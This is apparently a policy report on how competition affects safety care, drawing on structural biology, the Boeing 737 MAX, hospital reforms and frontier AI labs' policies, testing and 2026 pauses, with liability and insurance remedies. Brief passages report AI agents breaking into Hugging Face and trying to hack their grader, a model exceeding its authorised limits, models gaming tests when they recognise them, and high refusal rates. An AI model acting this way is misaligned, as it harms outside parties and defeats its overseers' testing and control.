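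To separate the effect of competition from any remaining effect of difficulty, Hill and Stein compared structural genomics groups, which have less reason to race, with other scientists. These groups receive public money to map as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. As proteins became more important, quality fell much more among the scientists who had to compete. If difficulty were the only cause, it should have fallen equally in both groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, though this assumes that important proteins are no harder for one group than for the other.

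Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species. Proteins from different species are often very similar, but human ones are in greater demand because of their medical uses, so scientists are more likely to race for them. This comparison works only if human proteins have no other feature that lowers the quality of research on them. Hill and Stein found that human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex.

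Finally, they surveyed 309 structural biologists, asking some to imagine a project on which a rival team was almost certainly working and others to imagine one with almost no chance of a rival. They assigned the two versions at random, so project difficulty can't explain the difference in the answers.

| Method | Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural genomics groups | Important and unimportant proteins, after subtracting the difference in the less competitive groups | Over 4 months less (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
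| Human proteins | A 3.3-point higher chance of a race | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey | A rival very likely or very unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

When facing competition, the scientists in the survey expected to finish about a third sooner but to drop few of their checks. They may have planned to save time by putting other projects aside, or they may not have wanted to admit to cutting corners. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers, competition also made people in other fields plan to finish sooner, and in most fields they planned fewer checks.

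The races had this effect even though losing was not a disaster. In an earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention. Racing can therefore be a problem even when the winner does not take everything, because a moderate advantage from being first can be enough to make people hurry.

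Scientists later closed about three quarters of the gap in quality with new versions of the same structures, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeats were meant to correct rushed work. The estimate doesn't subtract any benefit from having the first versions sooner.

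### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks, Boeing decided to fit new engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The resulting 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

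The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if it seemed too high. The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) explains that the software relied on a single sensor, although every 737 MAX had two and the aviation regulator's rules required more than one. In both crashes that sensor failed, and the pilots could not overcome the software. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors.

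The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) has a section on competitive pressure, and Business Jet Traveler lists production pressures among the problems the committee found. Boeing's customers also wanted to save money on training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, look unimportant.

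This account fits the theory of racing, but it can't show how much competition from Airbus contributed to the crashes. The investigators also blamed engineering failures, deception by Boeing and poor government oversight (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Without competitors, Boeing might have kept selling the older 737, or it might have made the same mistake to save money. Airbus was in the same race, and the A320neo has had no comparable crashes.

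Congress investigated Boeing because its aircraft had crashed, and had no reason to study companies that built safe products under similar pressure. More investigations of disasters therefore wouldn't show how often competition leads to them. Boeing's case also differs from the race models, in which developers take risks because they expect to gain from them. The 737 MAX cost Boeing billions of dollars, and the company seems to have misjudged how dangerous its design was. Competition may have contributed to that mistake by leaving less time to notice it.

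### When competition made care better

Airlines are a less alarming example. After the United States stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978, competition increased greatly and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Aircraft were improving at the same time, so the fall doesn't prove that competition was harmless. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were small. Competition could therefore reduce safety if it leaves companies short of money.

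A reform of English hospitals allows a clearer test. In 2006 the government let patients who needed planned treatment choose between hospitals but fixed the price hospitals received, so hospitals could attract patients with better care but not with lower prices. The reform applied everywhere, but it made little difference to a hospital with no others nearby. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared changes in death rates between areas with many competing hospitals and areas with few. Where the market was 10% less concentrated, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by nearly 3% more, with no increase in costs.

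The researchers looked at heart attacks because ambulances usually take these patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier people. Critics of this research have asked why competition for planned operations should improve emergency care so quickly. The reform may have led hospitals to improve their management, which would help all their patients.

An earlier reform had the opposite effect. In the 1990s, English hospitals could compete on price, and the public had little information about death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths from heart attacks. Hospitals improved what buyers could see and neglected the rest. The two reforms suggest that competition can help or harm safety in the same industry, depending on whether firms compete on price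 and what their customers know. What customers want also matters, as the New York emissions tests showed.

### From common failures to rare disasters

The evidence shows that a race can make careful people hurry and do worse work, but not that competition in general makes products less safe. In structural biology, the effect was moderate, with important projects taking about a fifth less time and their quality falling by less than half a standard deviation. None of these studies measures how much competition reduces safety in AI development.

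Even if we knew reliably how much testing time was lost, we would not know how much the danger increased, because that also depends on how quickly testing finds flaws. Suppose a developer cuts its testing from ten months to eight. If each month of testing catches 5% of the dangerous flaws that remain, the chance of missing a given flaw rises by about a tenth, from 60% to 66%. If each month catches half, the chance quadruples, from about 0.1% to 0.4%.

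Disasters are also too rare to study with the methods that worked on proteins and hospitals. Suppose competition doubled a company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2% a year. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need more than 20,000 company-years of records under strong competition and as many without it. Ten AI laboratories add only ten company-years each year, so a decade without a catastrophe would be very little evidence about whether racing has made one more likely.

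Developers of dangerous technologies would probably hurry too, but they may be less able to repair the results. Biologists could replace a poor structure a few years later, and Boeing could correct its software after the crashes, which killed 346 people. If a single accident caused irreversible harm on a large scale, developers might not get a second attempt. Higher stakes could make them more careful than someone playing for £2, but only if they noticed the danger and would bear enough of the loss themselves.

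## How the mechanisms show in frontier AI laboratories

Outsiders can observe a good deal of what the laboratories do, including which safety policies they publish, how long they give testers and whether they sometimes hold a model back. Most of these decisions have more than one plausible explanation, and nobody can yet measure how much racing adds to the chance of an AI disaster.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

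Many AI companies have a written policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards they would then add. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary, and at three leading laboratories they partly depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or speed up AI research. If a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall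 risk of severe harm.

How far OpenAI could relax its safeguards under the condition about overall risk depends on how the dangers from different models combine. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe and OpenAI's adds a separate 1%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its own model created a risk of 8%, the total would rise from about 11% to 17%, although OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. But if both models would help the same attackers in the same way, the total would stay at 10%, because those attackers already have the rival's model. The second case resembles Polborn's model, in which only the most reckless developer matters.

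Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In principle, the clause could also discourage recklessness, because a rival would gain less by dropping its safeguards if it expected OpenAI to do the same.

Google DeepMind takes a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It writes that some precautions benefit society much less unless other developers also take them, and that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether they do.

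Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to adequate safeguards regardless of what other developers did, though a footnote in the 2024 version allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, explains that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

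| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that theirs are safe | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

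"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. None of the three commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, where the race models predict that developers will take the least care. However, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

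These clauses fit the theory of shared catastrophe, in which a laboratory that slows down alone gives up its position and removes only part of the danger. But the same argument is convenient for a company that wants to drop an expensive promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes a different justification, that the old policy discouraged honest measurement. A company that would lose billions of dollars from a pause has a strong reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold that triggers one.

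Both companies have since had to apply or revise their policies. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its shares began trading, according to the *Financial Times* as summarised in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

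A law that penalises companies for breaking their own safety promises also gives them a reason to promise less in the documents it covers. Since January 2026, a Californian law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, and says that its internal practices go further. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticises Anthropic for being the first to write a weaker document of this kind, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally (reproduced in thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

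### How long companies test

The first-mover models predict that companies will shorten their tests when a rival is close. Most of the reporting on this concerns OpenAI. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI had released the model in May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

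In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that some testers now had only days to examine a new model. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also wrote that it had examined OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework a few days after the newspaper's report.

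The reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom may have had grievances against OpenAI. Still, the company did not deny that its tests had become shorter, so that claim is fairly reliable, but there is disagreement about whether the tests also became worse.

Besides competition, more frequent releases may also lead developers to shorten their tests. OpenAI writes in its framework that it can now release better models more often than ever and therefore needs tests that it can repeat quickly. A company that releases eight models a year and tests each for three weeks spends about as much time on testing as one that releases a single model and tests it for six months. If each model differs little from the last, the eight short tests may be enough. But they could all miss a danger that takes two months to find, unless testers can continue from where they stopped with the previous model.

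The time a developer spends on testing is also becoming a poorer measure of how careful it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in the tests. Longer testing might therefore reveal no further problems.

Evidence about other laboratories mostly concerns what they publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report only weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. A late report prevents outsiders from checking the safety tests before people start to use the model, though it doesn't prove that the tests were late or short.

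OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, states that a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development or release, and that the new requirements delay releases. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for testing time.

### Growing in order to survive

A company that will run out of money unless it grows may take risks that a secure company would refuse. Suppose a company is worth 100 if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. If it tests carefully, it has a 50% chance of growing fast enough to raise the money it needs. Skipping some tests raises that chance to 60%, but also creates a 5% chance of an accident that would ruin the company even if it raised the money. Careful testing is then worth 50 to the company and skipping tests is worth 57. If its funding were secure, careful testing would be worth 100 and skipping tests only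 95.

Several frontier laboratories have depended on investors to cover their losses. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more than it earned through 2029, although its revenue has grown a great deal since then. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic had recently had two profitable quarters as of September 2026. But Calvin's list also includes deals by Anthropic for $500 billion worth of computing power. Companies have to pay for such commitments out of future revenue, so even a profitable one may feel that it has to keep up with its competitors.

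Trout lists survival motives among the distortions that can affect how much care a firm takes, along with two others that could make them worse. The first is the winner's curse, in which the investors and founders who put the most money into a new technology tend to be those who overestimate its prospects. They may also underestimate its dangers. The second is the expectation of a government rescue, which leaves a company with less to lose from a disaster.

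There is little direct evidence that financial pressure has made a laboratory skip a particular test. Anthropic's largest announced delay fits the theory, since it came soon after the company became profitable and listed its shares. But other things had changed by then, including what its models could do, and OpenAI also paused work during 2026 while still seeking money from investors.

### What laboratories held back in 2026

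In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and adds that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic then held back some of their work.

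| Month in 2026 | Company | What it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Some of the final training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run of such training, until August 28 |
| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, tests and tool use involving its most capable models |
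| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber, except for a small group of vetted customers |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and the start of training for the next one, for at least six weeks |

Simple race models, in which any delay gives the prize to a rival, do not predict that developers will hold models back. But some of these decisions make commercial sense. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in OpenAI's tests. An agent that exceeds its instructions could damage a customer's files or systems, so OpenAI had reason to hold the model back even if it gave no weight to harm to outsiders.

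Customer demand is a weaker explanation for restrictions on hacking tools, because many of the possible victims are not customers. OpenAI gave its Astra model its highest cybersecurity risk rating on September 1, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this meant stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers who do authorised security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Selling it to everyone would probably have attracted more customers, but more people would have been harmed.

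Even here, OpenAI had selfish reasons to be careful. It might have to pay for attacks its agents carried out, and a second break-in within months would have hurt its reputation. OpenAI also reported that more groups were trying to copy its models through distillation. Restricting access makes such copying harder and so helps protect its trade secrets. The decision is therefore consistent with self-interest as well as concern for the public.

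Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain as a response to an accident. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's statement that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted it. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These clusters would make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model and for competitors to obtain Anthropic's methods, so even a company that cared only about its lead would have reason to spend money on them.

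Anthropic will also keep new models off general release until it is better at detecting misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as letting safety and security measures keep up with development. Misuse mostly harms people who are not customers, so customer demand explains this decision less easily than it explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

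The announcements are evidence of some care, but not necessarily of a large sacrifice. A company already moving at its most profitable speed loses little by going slightly slower, because the benefits of slowing almost offset the costs. In the earlier example of two laboratories splitting their budgets between speed and safety, one that cut its speed by a quarter on its own lost less than 4% of its expected profit. A six-week delay might cost much more than that if customers move to a rival and stay there.

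Some precautions require significant computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to train or run its own models.

Anthropic also accepts a shorter wait for itself than it wants for everyone. It bars a newly trained frontier model from capability research on its successors for 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, while Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. We would expect this from a laboratory that fears losing its place by waiting alone, but also from one that wants credit for caution without giving up much.

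### Whether rivals gained

Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held some back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Google may have gained users as a result, but these releases don't show that it did. It had presumably been developing the models since before its competitors paused, and the lead in AI had already been passing from one company to another every few weeks. A better test would compare how many business customers each company gained or lost during the pauses, adjusting for the quality and price of its models.

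РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI, in a call for common safety thresholds around the beginning of December, said its September pause had hurt its competitive position. The company wanted rules that would keep careful developers from being at a commercial disadvantage. A company asking for such rules has a reason to emphasise its losses, and the report gives no figure for them.

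Investors did not seem to object to Anthropic's delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the company's shares were up 8%, at $99, when it announced the delay. If investors had thought Anthropic would lose its lead by waiting six weeks, the price might have fallen. But one day's price is weak evidence, especially so soon after the shares began trading. Other news may have moved the price, and some investors may have liked the prospect of a law that would also slow Anthropic's competitors.

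### The dispute about slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. He had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers he now worries about from the weaker models of the time. Current models show more of the relevant behaviour, so he expects an extra year or two of research to achieve much more. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, delay likewise helps only if researchers learn enough while they wait.

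OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, responded favourably. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more doubtful. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed out that Meta delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

Meta's delay is evidence that a company can be careful without a common rule. Such voluntary care is more likely to be enough when a faulty release would hurt the company itself than when it could cause a catastrophe that would mostly harm others.

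Karpf suspects that the industry's leaders are poorly placed to decide how fast it should go. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when it proposed slowing down. A common speed limit can protect the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up. This self-interest could explain why Anthropic favours a slowdown and Meta, which has been behind, does not. It explains Musk's support less well, because his company was not in the lead either.

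The companies also disagree with their critics about whether a careful laboratory has to stay at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top," in which its example leads other companies to compete on safety. For example, when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

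Competition for researchers could therefore make laboratories more careful, as competition for customers who notice safety could, but only in practices that candidates can see and value. As thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, candidates may also exaggerate how much a practice matters to them because they want the job. The evidence that competition for researchers increases care comes mainly from Amodei, who has an interest in believing that his company improves its rivals.

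Amodei thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, but also works to some extent for those further behind. He acknowledges that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic went further after the White House Accord, saying that "you can't do safety from second place." A critic in the newsletter thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and considers even the best current safety practices inadequate.

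In Gan's model, adding a third laboratory to a race between two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To bring it back to 53%, a careful newcomer's example and research would have to cut the total hazard by a little under half. That is a lot to expect from hiring conversations and published papers, though the figures are rough and depend on Gan's assumptions. The newcomer would need much less influence to justify joining the race if a less careful company would otherwise take its place.

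Anthropic's record supports both sides to some extent. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions he considers costly, such as delaying the company's Mythos model, filtering aggressively for biological dangers and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin's list includes Anthropic weakening its safety policy and spending heavily on automating AI research. A company trying to influence a race from the front would probably do things on both lists, so we can't tell from the lists alone whether Anthropic's caution outweighs the speed it adds.

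### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, one of the best-known comparisons of laboratories. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Eight outside experts then graded eight companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing a catastrophe that could end humanity), governance and information sharing.

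Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, scored in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety. These grades came before the incidents and pauses of 2026, so they don't reflect how well the companies responded to them.

The institute is not neutral about the industry. It organised a public call for a pause in AI development in 2023, and in November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself. Outside experts assign the grades, but the institute chooses the indicators. Another organisation, SaferAI, scored the companies' risk management in July 2025 and also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, at 35% and 33%. It placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas Meta was well behind in the index. The order in the middle of the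 ranking therefore seems to depend on what the rater measures.

Both ratings rely heavily on published policies and test results. A laboratory that tests its models well but publishes little will get a lower grade than it deserves, and one that publishes good policies but ignores them may get a higher one. If customers or job candidates use the ratings, laboratories have a reason to improve, but mainly in ways that raters can see.

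The grades are evidence that financial pressure is not the main reason some companies take more care than others. If it were, Google and Meta should be the most careful, because their large advertising profits would let them survive falling behind in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had much less financial security in 2025 but received higher grades than either. Their founders' interest in safety may explain part of this, as may the attention they receive, because a company whose whole business is AI has more to lose from a reputation for building it carelessly.

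## Remedies and the mechanisms they act on

A remedy that corrects one distortion may leave the others unchanged. Liability, for example, gives a developer a reason to protect strangers, but it doesn't stop a competitor from releasing first.

### How much a developer should pay

In the accident model, a firm takes efficient care if it pays for all the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the decision to release a product, because holding it back also deprives customers of its benefits.

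Suppose a safe product earns the firm 1 and gives its customers a benefit of C on top of what they pay. An unsafe product does harm D, of which the firm must pay L. If the chance of danger is λ and the firm can sell for only one period, then

- the firm gains from releasing if 1 − λ > λL, which means λ < 1/(1 + L)
- society gains if (1 − λ)(1 + C) > λD, which means λ < 1/(1 + D/(1 + C)).

The two limits are the same when

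L = D/(1 + C).

If D is 30 and C is 2, the right liability is 10, and the firm releases when the chance of danger is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it paid all 30, it would release only below 1 in 31, or about 3%. At a risk of 5%, releasing is worth 1.35 to society, but a firm that pays 30 expects to lose 0.55 and holds the product back. A firm that pays 10 expects to gain 0.45, a third of society's gain. Testing first is also worth a third as much to this firm as to society, so without competitors it makes the socially best choice between testing and releasing.

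However, firms in this model can't make their products safer. A firm that pays for only a third of the harm has too little reason to buy precautions, and in Shavell's first example it would take no care. A government could correct both decisions by charging the full 30 and paying the firm 2 whenever its product proved safe. But this would cost public money, and the government would have to know how much customers gained.

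Setting liability at the right level also doesn't stop two firms from racing. It makes their joint profit proportional to society's gain, but each firm considers only its own profit, including what it takes from its rival. In the earlier release-timing model, with perfect tests, identical technologies, a 30% risk and a leader's share of 80%, the liability was 3, which is the right amount if C is 2 and D is 9. Society would gain 2.1 if both firms tested first, but both release immediately, and society gains only 1.5. A liability above about 3.7 would make them test first. But it would also deter a firm without competitors from some worthwhile releases, because in the one-period case that firm would accept a risk of at most 21% instead of 25%.

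Reducing the reward for being first acts on the race more directly. Governments could, for instance, require AI companies to let customers take their data and settings to another supplier. In the earlier example, when the technologies were only partly alike, cutting the leader's share from 80% to 60% ended the race. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers a cheaper alternative. They also suggest giving academics more computing power, because more varied methods would make it less likely that all models had the same flaws.

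These measures can cause problems of their own. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and a smaller first-mover advantage may leave each firm waiting for the other to take the risk, as happened in the earlier example with poor tests and a leader's share of 60%.

### When the harm is too large to pay for

Liability does little to deter harm beyond what a company can pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that an AI disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The article proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. After a smaller accident, courts could use them to charge the company for a catastrophe that the same carelessness might have caused.

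Suppose a company has assets of 100. A flaw in its product has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs 1, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 10,000. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 10, but the company counts only 0.1 of it, because it can't lose more than 100. If courts added 99 to the damages for the small accident, the company would expect to pay another 9.9 and would count the whole risk.

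This remedy works only if small accidents come before the large one and have the same causes. A developer could fix the flaw behind the small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and if they overestimated it, developers would take too much care.

### Liability and innovation

Critics of strict liability worry that it discourages useful products. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers and found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level in their sample, liability raised the ratio of research and development spending to sales by 15%. The effect was stronger for research into products than into production processes, as we would expect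 if firms were redesigning products to make them safer.

Two studies by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo also differ on how liability affects innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices when American states limited doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors who were less afraid of lawsuits had less use for devices that reduced the risk of error. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examined implants. Around 1990, after the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for it. Large suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and patents for implants fell sharply compared with those for other devices.

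A supplier that earns little from a product but could owe huge damages for it has good reason to leave the market. Companies that sell data or computing power to AI developers could leave for the same reason if courts made them pay for disasters. Neither study shows whether the lost or added inventions were worth their cost, so we can't determine the best level of liability from these results.

Strict liability can also be an expensive way to compensate people. According to LexBlog, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that many victims already have health insurance for their injuries. If companies insure against the same injuries, customers pay for that cover again through higher prices. Geistfeld concludes that stricter liability could leave people worse off even if it reduced accidents.

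### Insurance that funds research

Trout argues that insurance can make companies more careful when they would otherwise take too little care, even though the insurer pays for the harm. An insurer can demand precautions, charge careless companies more and pay for safety research.

An insurer that covers the whole industry has the strongest reason to fund research. In the earlier example of four firms whose findings all leaked, one insurer responsible for all the harm would spend the efficient 10 instead of 5. Trout cites studies, including one of Swiss housing insurance, in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. If an insurer with competitors pays for research that makes its customers safer, another insurer may then offer those customers a lower price.

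He therefore proposes requiring only the few developers of the most capable models to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need about $2 billion of cover or more. They could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft have captives, but a captive would have no more reason than its owner to worry about harm to the rest of the industry.

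Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would sell this much cover. He expects annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the insured amount for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects the market to fail above $500 million. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. If they didn't form one, the government could make insurance companies offer cover jointly. American nuclear operators use both arrangements for different risks.

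The mandate could overcorrect if insurers charged too much for a danger they didn't understand. At a premium of 10% of the cover, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If the chance of a full claim were 0.5% a year, the expected claims would be $10 million a year. Trout thinks that the leading developers could afford high premiums and that smaller ones could carry less cover.

Insurance would also leave much of the catastrophic risk unaddressed. If a disaster did $100 billion of harm, an insurer with a $2 billion policy would cover only 2% of it. Trout expects that once a loss is large enough, making it larger would barely change how hard insurers try to prevent it, but they might still neglect precautions that only a much larger loss would justify. Insurance slows a race only if premiums rise with the speed of development or release, because a fixed premium would leave a company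 with the same incentive to be first.

### Objections to relying on insurers

Insurance does little to encourage care unless companies have something to insure against, so comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that it probably won't work without liability. The European Commission has dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But a revised EU law on defective products, which member states had to adopt by December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI. The law helps people who are injured or lose property, but not every victim of an AI disaster.

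The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually do more than limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. Trout reports that critics cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, base their doubts about insurance on its record with cyberattacks. Insurers had little data, because companies rarely had to report attacks, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. They then doubled or tripled many premiums. Most had companies fill in a long questionnaire but then set prices by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who kept the findings of investigations out of later court cases. This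 reduced what companies might have to pay without making another attack less likely.

Replying in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees that these dangers are real but thinks insurers can learn. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and require some basic protections. AI insurers could attack a model themselves to look for weaknesses, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction. He also points out that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000, and the insurers proved roughly right.

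That is one success, and reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do. Trout's reply is stronger on the amount of risky activity. Even if an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it can charge more to a company that releases models more widely. That gives both companies a reason to limit their releases, but not to test better.

Trout's employer helps insurers price AI risks, so he stands to gain from a larger market, though he reports finishing the research before he joined. Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that insurers could handle some AI risks well, such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to provide good data.

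### Joint research and shared information

Developers can also deal with spillovers by paying for research together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The forum develops common testing methods and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about threats, worrying new capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

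This kind of sharing is most useful when companies would otherwise repeat the same work or miss each other's warnings, as in the earlier example of two firms with poor tests. But companies may hold back a finding that would help a rival's product, and the forum cannot make them reveal it.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Its own models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, but the tests were voluntary, and either company could refuse next time.

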